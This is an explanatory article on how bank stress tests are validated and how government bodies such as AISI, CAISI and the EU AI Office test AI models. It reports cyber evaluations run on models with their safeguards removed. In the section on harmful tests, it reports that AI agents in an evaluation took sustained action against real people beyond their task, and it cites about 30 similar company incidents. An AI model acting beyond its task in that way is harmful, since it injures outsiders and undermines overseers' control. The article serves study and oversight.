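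Flannery and colleagues looked for signs that publishing results does harm. They found that tested banks gained about four more analysts than other large banks did, and that the analysts' forecasts became no less accurate, which is evidence against the worry, raised by Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, that official results discourage private research. They found no sign that tested banks lent less to one another, which the Hirshleifer effect might have caused, or that they shifted their lending towards the types of loan on which the Federal Reserve projected low losses. They warn that nearly all of this evidence comes from calm years, and that they could see only broad categories of loans. Their data would not show a bank replacing safe company loans with risky ones, as Barr fears.

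Price reactions also cannot show that the information was correct, because investors may change their minds in the wrong direction. In the 40-bank example, the persuasive test produces a large reaction partly because investors become more confident about six weak banks. Dexia had a high ratio in the July 2011 results and was broken up less than three months later. If investors bought its shares because of that ratio, an event study would have counted their purchases as evidence that the test was informative.

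## Checks against later failures, outside estimates and laboratory experiments

Researchers have checked the accuracy of stress test results against estimates made independently of the supervisor, what later happened to the banks, and how banks and depositors behave. Supervisors' loss projections have done better in these checks than the capital requirements based on them.

### Capital needs implied by share prices

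Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compare official capital shortfalls with a measure they calculate from public data. Their measure, called SRISK, is the capital a listed bank would have to raise if the share market fell by 40 percent in six months. They estimate how much of its own market value the bank would lose from the way its shares have moved with the market, and they assume that its debts stay the same:

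SRISK = *k* × debt − (1 − *k*) × (1 − *L*) × market value

*L* is the fraction of its market value that the bank loses, and *k* is the capital it should have as a share of its debt plus market value. Acharya and colleagues set *k* at 8 percent for American banks and 5.5 percent for European ones, because European accounting rules make the same bank look larger.

Suppose a bank owes 125, its shares are worth 8 and they would lose half their value (the numbers are invented). The shares would be worth 4, and debt and shares together would be 129. Since 5.5 percent of 129 is 7.1, the bank would be 3.1 short.

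| Test | Listed banks compared | Official shortfall | Banks short | SRISK | Banks short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2009 | 18 | $63bn | 9 | $674bn | 18 |
| EU, 2010 | 50 | €0.2bn | 1 | €796bn | 48 |
| EU, 2011 | 53 | €1.2bn | 4 | €886bn | 51 |

The official figures are lower than the published totals because they exclude unlisted banks, which have no share price. A large gap does not by itself discredit a test, since the American test of 2009, usually counted a success, found a capital shortfall less than a tenth of SRISK. The European gap was much larger, at more than 700 to one in 2011. Two student theses, Barranca's *Comparative Macroprudential Stress Testing* (2024) and Bürger's *Risk Metrics in Europe* (2024), repeated the comparison for the European tests of 2016 and 2018 and reached similar conclusions.

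### Where the gap comes from

Share prices fell much less in the European scenario, by 10 to 20 percent over two years, but the projected losses were about the same size. In the 2011 test, the listed banks' projected losses were €381 billion before income, while the 40 percent crash would cut their market value by €402 billion. The two methods also ranked the banks similarly by loss. Acharya and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

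The two methods differ in how they get from losses to required capital. The official test subtracted the banks' projected income from the €381 billion of losses, leaving a net loss of €70 billion. It then set required capital in proportion to risk-weighted assets, while SRISK sets it in proportion to everything the bank has borrowed.

Risk weights can reverse the ranking of two banks by capital ratio. Bank A, the invented bank from the earlier examples, has total assets of 135, risk-weighted assets of 100 and capital of 7 after the scenario. Bank C, also invented, has the same total assets, but 110 of them are government bonds with a risk weight of zero and the other 25 are company loans. Its capital after the scenario is 4.

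| | Bank A | Bank C |
|---|---|---|
| Capital after the scenario | 7 | 4 |
| Share of risk-weighted assets | 7% | 16% |
| Spare capital with a hurdle of 5% of risk-weighted assets | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Shortfall with a hurdle of 5.5% of total assets | 0.4 | 3.4 |

Bank C looks safer on the official measure, but a 4 percent fall in the value of its bonds would use up all its capital. Acharya and colleagues found the same reversal across the 2011 test. The banks with the most spare capital by the official measure tended to have the largest SRISK, with a rank correlation of −0.79. When they recalculated the requirement as 5.5 percent of total assets, the correlation became +0.68 and the banks' combined capital shortfall rose from €1.2 billion to €390 billion.

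Raising the hurdle to 9 percent of risk-weighted assets would have produced a shortfall of €139 billion, but Dexia would still have had more capital than required. It had one of the lowest average risk weights in the test, and almost a third of its balance sheet was in risky government bonds.

Part of the agreement between SRISK and the ratio based on total assets is arithmetic, since both grow with a bank's total liabilities. Large banks therefore tend to have large shortfalls on either measure. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that size matters. Among the 15 largest banks, they found that SRISK's negative correlation with the official measure was no longer significant, while its positive correlation with the measure based on total assets remained, at 0.74.

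### Share prices as the yardstick

Acharya and colleagues checked both measures against the last six months of 2011, when European shares fell by about 21 percent. Banks that SRISK's method rated as riskier tended to have more volatile shares over those months (a rank correlation of 0.54), while official risk weights had no reliable relation to volatility. But SRISK's method uses share prices, which gives it an advantage in a test based on share volatility.

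The result for share returns is less clear. Banks' official capital ratios after the scenario had a rank correlation of 0.29 with returns, compared with 0.35 for the market-based ratio and 0.21 for the ratio of capital to total assets. The ratio that Acharya and colleagues recommend adding, capital to total assets, therefore did worse than the official ratio they criticise. Volatility and the example of Dexia support their argument against relying on risk weights alone better than returns do.

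Market prices also overreact. If the shares of the bank in the first example drop from 8 to 6 in a bad month, its SRISK rises from 3.1 to 4.0, even though its loans have not changed. Something similar happened in 2016. According to the University of Lausanne, the SRISK of 34 listed European banks was €675 billion in December 2015 and rose by €207 billion over the next six months, which included the Brexit vote. A supervisor who turned such a figure into a requirement would demand the most capital when banks were least able to raise it, and might force them to sell assets into a falling market. Acharya and colleagues raise this objection themselves and propose the measure as a benchmark for supervisors, not a rule.

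SRISK does not always exceed the official shortfall. For the ECB's 2014 assessment, Acharya and colleagues estimated SRISK at €450 billion, against an official shortfall of €20 billion. Nearly two thirds of the €450 billion was in France and Germany, where the listed banks had no official shortfall. But in Greece the official shortfall was €8.7 billion and SRISK was €4.4 billion. Greek banks had high risk weights, and their shares were worth over 8 percent of their assets, compared with about 2 percent in Germany.

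Nobody can say which of these figures was right. Most of the 51 European banks that had a capital shortfall in 2011 according to SRISK survived, but the ECB lent banks about €1 trillion soon afterwards, and some might not have survived without those loans.

### Banks that got into trouble after a good result

The Spanish bank Banco Popular took part in the European test of July 2016, which had no pass mark. It finished the adverse scenario with a capital ratio of about 7 percent, above the 5.5 percent hurdle used in the 2014 test. In June 2017, depositors were withdrawing money so quickly that the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail, and Santander bought it overnight for one euro. Shareholders and holders of the bank's riskiest debt lost their entire investment.

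Whether Popular's result was a false pass depends on how investors used it. The 2016 results put Popular among the weakest few of 51 banks, which was fair warning to investors who used them to rank banks. But they misled investors who asked only whether Popular would still have adequate capital after a recession, since the bank failed without one. Like Dexia, Popular ran out of cash before it ran out of capital.

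Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, failed in March 2023 without having taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. American regulators had eased the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019, and its first test was due in 2024. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds when interest rates were near zero, and the bonds lost value when rates rose by more than four percentage points in a year. On 8 March it announced a loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

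The Federal Reserve's stress test would probably not have caught the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. The scenarios of 2021 and 2022 were deep recessions with very low interest rates, in which the bank's bonds would have held or gained value. Feldberg (2024), a former Federal Reserve analyst, testified to Congress in *Stress Testing* that even a scenario of rising rates might have missed it. He cites a calculation by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, that higher rates would also have raised the bank's interest income and offset some of the fall in its bonds' value. Feldberg remarks that Covas may have been "talking his book", but accepts the point, which the IMF had also made in 2020.

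A different measure would have given a warning. Banks can calculate how much the value of everything they own, minus everything they owe, would change if interest rates moved. Silicon Valley Bank's annual reports put the loss from a two-percentage-point rise at 22 percent at the end of 2020 and 35 percent at the end of 2021. Under an international standard that the United States never adopted, supervisors would treat a bank as an outlier if the loss exceeded 15 percent of its main capital. The bank's percentages have a different base from the 15 percent threshold, but they are far above it. Both of the bank's figures were public, and depositors seem to have ignored them until it announced an actual loss.

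Feldberg gives an earlier example of stress tests wrongly passing firms. From 2002 to 2008, American law required stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. The results showed both comfortably meeting their capital requirements until the government had to take them over in September 2008. Their supervisor never updated the model as mortgage lenders loosened their standards, partly because the law required it to publish every equation before changing it.

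### What a round without failures can show

No bank in the Federal Reserve's tests had failed by March 2023, and Europe has had only a handful of rescues soon after a good result. Suppose supervisors have published 300 annual results and none of the banks failed within a year. If each bank had a 1 percent chance of failing every year, independently of the others, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures, so the record cannot rule out a failure rate just below 1 percent. When no banks fail, even a test that revealed nothing about them would have the same record.

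Rounds in which every bank clears the minimum raise a similar difficulty. All 32 banks cleared it in the American test of 2026, as did every bank in the previous three tests. The table gives the chance that 32 banks all pass, assuming for simplicity that a sound bank always passes and that the banks' results are independent.

| | If 10% of banks are weak | If 1% of banks are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Test that catches 90% of weak banks | 5% | 75% |
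| Test that catches 10% of weak banks | 72% | 97% |

A round in which every bank passes is strong evidence against only one of the four cases, the one where a good test is applied to a system with many weak banks. Readers can conclude very little from such a round unless they already trust the test, in which case they can conclude that the banks are sound.

A supervisor could learn more by running a bank it knows to be weak through the same models, such as Silicon Valley Bank as it stood at the end of 2021. Now that the Federal Reserve has released its equations, outsiders could try this with the bank's public accounts, though only roughly. In the 2026 scenario, the bank would presumably gain on its bonds because interest rates fall.

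### Projected losses against actual losses

Losses are easier to check than failures because every bank has some each year, but the crisis assumed in a stress test almost never happens. *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017) therefore uses the tests to estimate how sensitive each bank is to the economy. In 2014, banks projected their losses in each main country under a baseline and an adverse scenario. If growth is the only economic measure used, a bank might project losses of 0.6 percent of its loans if output grows by 2 percent and 1 percent if it shrinks by 1 percent. If output then grows by 0.5 percent, halfway between the two, the method predicts a loss of just under 0.8 percent.

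They fed the growth, inflation and unemployment that actually occurred into these estimates and compared the predicted losses with the losses in the banks' accounts. The predictions were informative and, on average, neither too high nor too low, for both large and small banks. They also looked at how the shares of 45 listed banks responded to 949 pieces of economic news that differed from forecasts. Shares moved more at the banks whose test results implied greater sensitivity, though investors may already have known which banks were more sensitive.

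This agrees with Acharya and colleagues' finding on losses, and together the two studies indicate that the European tests were weaker in their capital requirement than in their loan loss estimates. But the years after 2013 were a slow recovery, and a model that predicts ordinary losses well may still fail in a deep recession, when borrowers who have always paid stop paying at the same time. Philippon and colleagues also excluded 32 banks with restructuring plans agreed after state support, probably including some of the weakest. They examined only loans, so their result does not apply to Dexia's funding or Silicon Valley Bank's bonds.

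They also found that the 2011 test was of poorer quality than the 2014 one, and that banks in countries with weak banking systems tended to understate their sensitivity. The 2014 scenarios were no softer for those countries than for others, although the European auditors later criticised the 2018 scenario for being softer for them.

### Banks that adjust their own models

In Europe, banks calculate their own losses, so they can change the result by changing their models. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, used the method of Philippon and colleagues to recover the models of 50 banks from the 2014 and 2016 tests. They then ran each year's models on the other year's scenario and loans. The table gives total projected loan losses in the adverse scenario.

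| Scenario and loans | With the banks' 2014 models | With their 2016 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 test | €254bn | €387bn |
| 2016 test | €237bn | €179bn |

Each set of models produces a lower loss than the other set in the test for which the banks used it. Niepmann and Stebunovs say losses in 2016 would have been 20 percent higher with the old models, though the totals in their table imply an increase of a third. The difference averaged 2.8 percent of a bank's main capital.

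Model changes most favoured the banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most because of the new scenario and their new loans. Banks that use internal models to set their risk weights made larger changes. The changes were unrelated to whether a bank's share of bad loans had risen or fallen, though one would expect a relation if the models were responding to risk.

Some of this pattern could come from the method. If the estimated 2014 model overstates what a bank would lose in the 2016 scenario, the scenario appears to add too much to losses and the new model appears to take too much away. The model changes were also partly improvements, because the 2016 models predicted actual losses better overall, and the improvement was larger at weaker banks. But a bank can correct a model's errors and still choose, among the defensible corrections, those that help its results. Niepmann and Stebunovs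 argue that the better predictions would have made the adjustments hard for supervisors to detect.

Niepmann and Stebunovs also report that after the 2016 European results, share prices and the cost of insuring bank debt both rose more at banks whose model changes had cut their projected losses most. Investors apparently expected lower capital requirements, which please shareholders and worry lenders. In the American tests, by contrast, Guerrieri and Modugno found that a better result made a bank's debt slightly cheaper to insure. The difference makes sense if investors trusted the Federal Reserve's calculations more than the European banks' own. The European evidence is weak, however, because in Niepmann and Stebunovs' slides the link with share prices is not statistically significant and the link with insurance costs only barely is.

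### Predictable results

The Federal Reserve runs its own models, so banks can't adjust them, but they can learn to predict the results. According to Philippon and colleagues, Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks with high projected losses in the American test of 2013 tended to have them in 2014 too, and that the ranking hardly depended on the scenario used. Risk.net's *DFAST monoculture is its own test* describes a stronger result from a 2017 working paper by the Office of Financial Research, a unit of the US Treasury. In the tests of 2015 to 2017, banks' loan loss rates in the milder of two crisis scenarios had a "nearly perfect linear relationship" with those in the harsher one.

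If three banks lose 2, 4 and 6 percent of their loans in one scenario and 3, 6 and 9 percent in the other, the second scenario adds no information about which banks are weaker.

Predictable results can still be accurate. A credit-card lender will have high losses in any recession, and a ranking that changed sharply every year would be harder to believe. The evidence on rankings cannot show whether banks have used this predictability to game the test. Researchers cannot repeat the 2017 comparison on newer tests because the Federal Reserve has used only one crisis scenario in the main test since 2020.

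### Whether influence buys leniency

In *Bank Stress Testing* (2023), Thomas Schneider, Philip Strahan and Jun Yang tested a more cynical explanation for lenient results, that banks capture their supervisors. They used the fact that American banks also had to run the test with their own models. If the Federal Reserve went easy on powerful banks, its projections for them should be mild relative to the banks' own.

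Schneider and colleagues found that the largest trading banks lost more capital under the Federal Reserve's models than under their own, by a margin almost 1.5 percentage points greater than at other banks. The largest trading banks were also more likely to fail the test than other banks with the same numerical results, even though they planned their dividends more cautiously. Neither spending on lobbying nor connections with regulators was associated with milder numerical results. Banks with connections were somewhat less likely to fail the qualitative part, in which supervisors judged how well a bank managed its risks. Schneider and colleagues are cautious about this result because connections had weak effects everywhere else, but the qualitative part gave supervisors the most room for judgement.

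The first result also fits what Niepmann and Stebunovs found in Europe, because a wide gap may mean that the trading banks' own models were too lenient, not that the Federal Reserve's were especially strict. The design compares banks with one another, so it would miss any leniency that the whole industry won, such as fewer required tests or an easier scenario for every bank. Schneider and colleagues warn that recent changes of this sort have created new opportunities for regulatory capture. Most American banks no longer have to run the test themselves, which also makes the comparison harder to repeat.

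### Depositors in the laboratory

In every check so far, researchers have had to guess which banks were sound, but in a laboratory the experimenter decides. König-Kersting, Trautmann and Vlahu (2020), in *Bank instability*, studied how depositors react to information about the condition of banks, both when the banks were economically linked and when they were not.

More precise information helped strong banks keep their deposits. It hurt weaker but solvent banks, as models of runs and insurance predict it will in calm times. König-Kersting and colleagues found that depositors recognised when links between banks made news about one bank relevant to another, rather than panicking indiscriminately. Flannery and colleagues' evidence on untested American banks suggests that investors do the same.

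The gains of the weaker American banks in May 2009 are compatible with this result if disclosure hurts weaker banks only when they have no outside backing.

This kind of laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of disclosure, which no event study can do. It cannot measure how large the effect would be at real banks, where many depositors have insurance and large companies may have millions at stake. It also cannot recreate a day like 9 March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank's customers, many of whom knew one another, could move their money by phone.

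## What government tests of AI models examine, publish and can compel

Governments have begun to test AI models themselves, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office do this work. AISI and CAISI have no power over developers. AISI publishes detailed results, but CAISI stopped publishing its results in 2026. The AI Office can demand access to a model and order its withdrawal from the European market, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce those demands with fines.

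### Who runs the tests and how they get the models

AISI, founded in 2023, is a directorate of the UK science department. It designs its own tests, sometimes with outside help. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build its newest one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Developers have agreed to give AISI access to some models before launch, though no British law obliges them to. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI wrote that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes instead to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

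CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also depends on agreements with developers. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release, and experts from other agencies may take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

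CAISI does this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because President Trump has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but most documents about it use the old name.

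On 2 June 2026 Trump gave the security agencies their own role in testing AI models. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary programme for developers and a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

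According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a developer that joins the programme gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty days is enough to run an existing test but probably too short to build a new one for a model that turns out to have unexpected abilities, since AISI's newest test took five months to prepare.

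The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The AI Office can ask for the developer's documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. The Act does not establish a routine government test before launch, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

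### Bringing out what a model can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out, a process they call elicitation. The largest step is usually removing the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. CAISI often receives models with safeguards reduced or removed, and AISI's recent tests of OpenAI's models also ran without safeguards.

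Testing a model without its safeguards measures what it could do for somebody who got past them, but not how difficult getting past them would be. A high score therefore does not measure how dangerous the public version is.

Testers also choose how much work a model may do, usually by setting a limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its larger tests of Anthropic's model. Results were still improving at that limit, and AISI expected a higher limit to improve them further. Any score therefore depends partly on the limit the tester chose.

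The European code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025 and most of the large developers have signed, calls for developers to make a serious effort at elicitation in their own tests and to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. AISI has also run large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds. The classified American benchmark covers only cyberattacks.

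### Three published British tests

AISI's cyber tests are the best-documented government tests of AI models. In the smaller ones, a model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Until April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts, each allowed up to 50 million tokens.

For a larger test, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Nobody defended this network or a second one, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

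In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the newest models had by then saturated AISI's tests. AISI had warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart, a problem that also arises in bank tests when every bank passes.

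Its answer was Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted weaknesses. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it.

| | The Last Ones, April | The Last Ones, May | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | Newer version of the same model | GPT-6.2 Astra |
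| Planted weaknesses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defences | No active defenders | No active defenders | Automated protection, no human defenders |
| Attempts that succeeded | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy test. Both this article and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lead with the fastest run, which took five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI counted only completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, and the press accounts do not give the number of unfinished runs.

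Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the April and May versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have come out this far ahead by chance about one time in five. Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, gives stronger evidence of improvement. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are more convincing, since a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have only a 5 percent chance of doing that.

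A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. Someone who makes ten attempts, each with a 30 percent chance, will succeed at least once 97 percent of the time. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't hinder later ones, which was true in The Last Ones because the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. At a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the staff.

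The conditions of the December test made the task easier. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, the software lacked the latest security updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and entirely on-site, while most companies now use outside cloud services. But AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The NCSC adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

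AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about what the two models can do in the network AISI built, but less clearly right about the network it meant to build, because nobody has yet reported whether the models would succeed without the configuration error.

### When the test itself does harm

Realistic tests of a model's dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now restricts internet access more tightly, monitors evaluations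 as they run and has reconsidered how it designs them.

These controls are clearly necessary, but they may keep tests from eliciting everything a model can do. A model that cannot look things up online, as an attacker could, may do worse in a test than in real use. Anyone comparing AISI's results from before and after the pause should check whether the test conditions were the same.

Companies have had similar accidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security firm, counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. In mid-October NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on preventing and handling incidents during training and evaluation. The piece criticises the guidance for addressing the organisations that run the tests but not the outsiders whose systems the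 agents reached.

### What the public gets to see

AISI publishes scores, numbers of attempts, budgets and long lists of caveats, but does not say whether a model should be released. It chooses what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many evaluations it has not published.

CAISI has published results in the past too. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd praises two reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from September 2025 and May 2026, for warning American businesses about security weaknesses. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so CAISI could test them without asking the company. Many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations were possible only because a developer cooperated, and a developer may be less willing to cooperate if it expects bad publicity.

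In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. According to Gizmodo, one of them was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd wrote to Cairncross on 26 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish as far as possible, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. ABC News found in November that publication had not resumed.

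CAISI still publishes work on testing methods. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model's help. The public can read how American officials think a test should work, but not the results of their own tests.

There is a reasonable case for this secrecy. Attackers could learn which model to use from a report that names the one best at breaking into networks. Developers who knew a benchmark's contents could train their models to do well, or badly, on it. The NSA can also use classified knowledge about real attacks, which it could not do in a public test.

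Budd counters that open results help every researcher who builds on them. Secrecy also removes the means of finding mistakes. Outsiders learned about the configuration error in Zero Energy because AISI published it, and they could then discount the result. Under the June order, even the developer may not get a full account, since the NSA director decides when to share an assessment with developers and researchers.

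Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned a few months later. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Without published results, outsiders cannot check which view is right.

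The AI Office has wide discretion over what it publishes. The AI Act does not require it to release evaluation results, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect developers' trade secrets.

### What happens after a bad result

AISI can tell the developer what it finds, warn ministers or publish. After the December results, the warning went mainly to possible victims. The NCSC told British organisations to take offline any old systems they could not monitor and to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Safeguarded versions of the OpenAI models were already public.

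| Tester | If the developer refuses access | If the model does something alarming |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | No legal penalty | Advises the developer and the government, and may publish |
| CAISI | No legal penalty | Gives feedback, in the hope of "voluntary product improvements" |
| NSA and other agencies, June order | No penalty, since the programme is voluntary | May designate the model as covered and share its assessment |
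| AI Office | Fine | Can require changes, restrict the model or order its withdrawal |

The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million. The AI Office can fine a company for breaking the underlying duties, refusing access, giving misleading answers or ignoring an order. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

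The AI Office has the legal power to withdraw a model, but the model may have been in use for months by the time officials have asked for documents, found them insufficient and run their own evaluation. The Commission also cannot recall a model whose files people have already downloaded.

The United States has added voluntary commitments rather than new powers, through an accord that the White House and six companies announced on 29 September. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* lists signatures from the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and from Elon Musk. The companies committed to internal evaluations, independent outside audits and oversight by their boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The accord does not provide for a government test, and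 by November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies comply. A White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, so its advice is due in early 2027.

Voluntary arrangements have worked better than one might expect, given that they are not binding. The leading American developers have all agreed to some testing, and several supply versions of their models without safeguards, which a company that wanted only to look safe would not do. But cooperation is easiest while a bad result has few consequences, and nobody knows whether a developer would keep sharing models if a test could delay a valuable launch.

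### What the testers claim for their tests

None of these bodies claims that a test certifies a model as safe. AISI says it aims to understand what advanced AI can do and develop ways to reduce the risks. CAISI's agreements are meant to give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition, and to encourage developers to improve their products. The AI Act comes closest to a safety rule, but compliance shows only that a developer has assessed and reduced serious risks, not that none remain.

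The testers also state the limits of results that look alarming. In April AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the December results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

A model that solves a test has the ability at least under those conditions, but a model may fail because of the test itself. Mythos Preview could not finish the Cooling Tower test in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the test.

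## Arguing from bank tests to AI tests: which lessons hold

A government that tests AI models, like a bank supervisor, must decide how severe to make the tests, which results count as bad, which dangers to leave out and how much to publish. Bank supervisors have made these choices since 2009, so researchers have looked to them for lessons. A lesson from bank tests applies to AI tests only if the conditions that made it true for banks also hold for AI models. For instance, public money made it safer to expose weak banks because it stopped depositors from rushing to withdraw their savings. That reason doesn't apply to AI models, which have no depositors.

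### Who has compared the two

Judge wrote her account of bank stress tests for a Microsoft project on testing AI. She emphasizes that the benefits of a stress test depend on the conditions in which supervisors run it. In early 2009, supervisors could base the scenario on hardships the economy was already suffering. AI testers can similarly base cyberattack scenarios on the incidents of 2026, but there is no known case of a biological weapon built with a model's help.

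Microsoft published Judge's paper with seven others, on fields from civil aviation to pharmaceuticals, and concluded that no analogy fits AI perfectly. Its summary groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity, as fields where tests may serve more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. Aircraft and medicines undergo strict tests before anyone may use them. The summary's description of bank tests fits the European ones better than the American one, in which a larger projected loss automatically raises a bank's capital requirement. Microsoft also develops AI models, so it has an interest in tests that provide information without imposing requirements.

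*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes the methods banks use to manage faulty models and applies them to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a stress test of what would happen to the financial system if many firms relied on similar AI models that failed together. That would be a new kind of bank test, so it doesn't depend on an analogy between bank tests and AI tests.

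### Matching the levers

The closest match to a bank test's severity is the effort testers put into elicitation. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year of testing, lists methods such as rewording the instructions, training the model further on similar tasks, and connecting it to software that lets it use the internet. At the time, AISI thought it was still far from eliciting everything a determined attacker could.

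A harsher scenario can fail a sound bank, as it failed Bank B in the first section. Extra elicitation seldom leads to the equivalent mistake, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, whereas a bank supervisor only calculates what would happen. But AISI warns that testers will overestimate a model if they prepare it on the test tasks, and they can also give it help that no real attacker would have. Still, a harsher AI test is generally more informative. A tester who wanted a lenient result could spend less time on elicitation, and outsiders would not notice unless the tester published its methods and limits.

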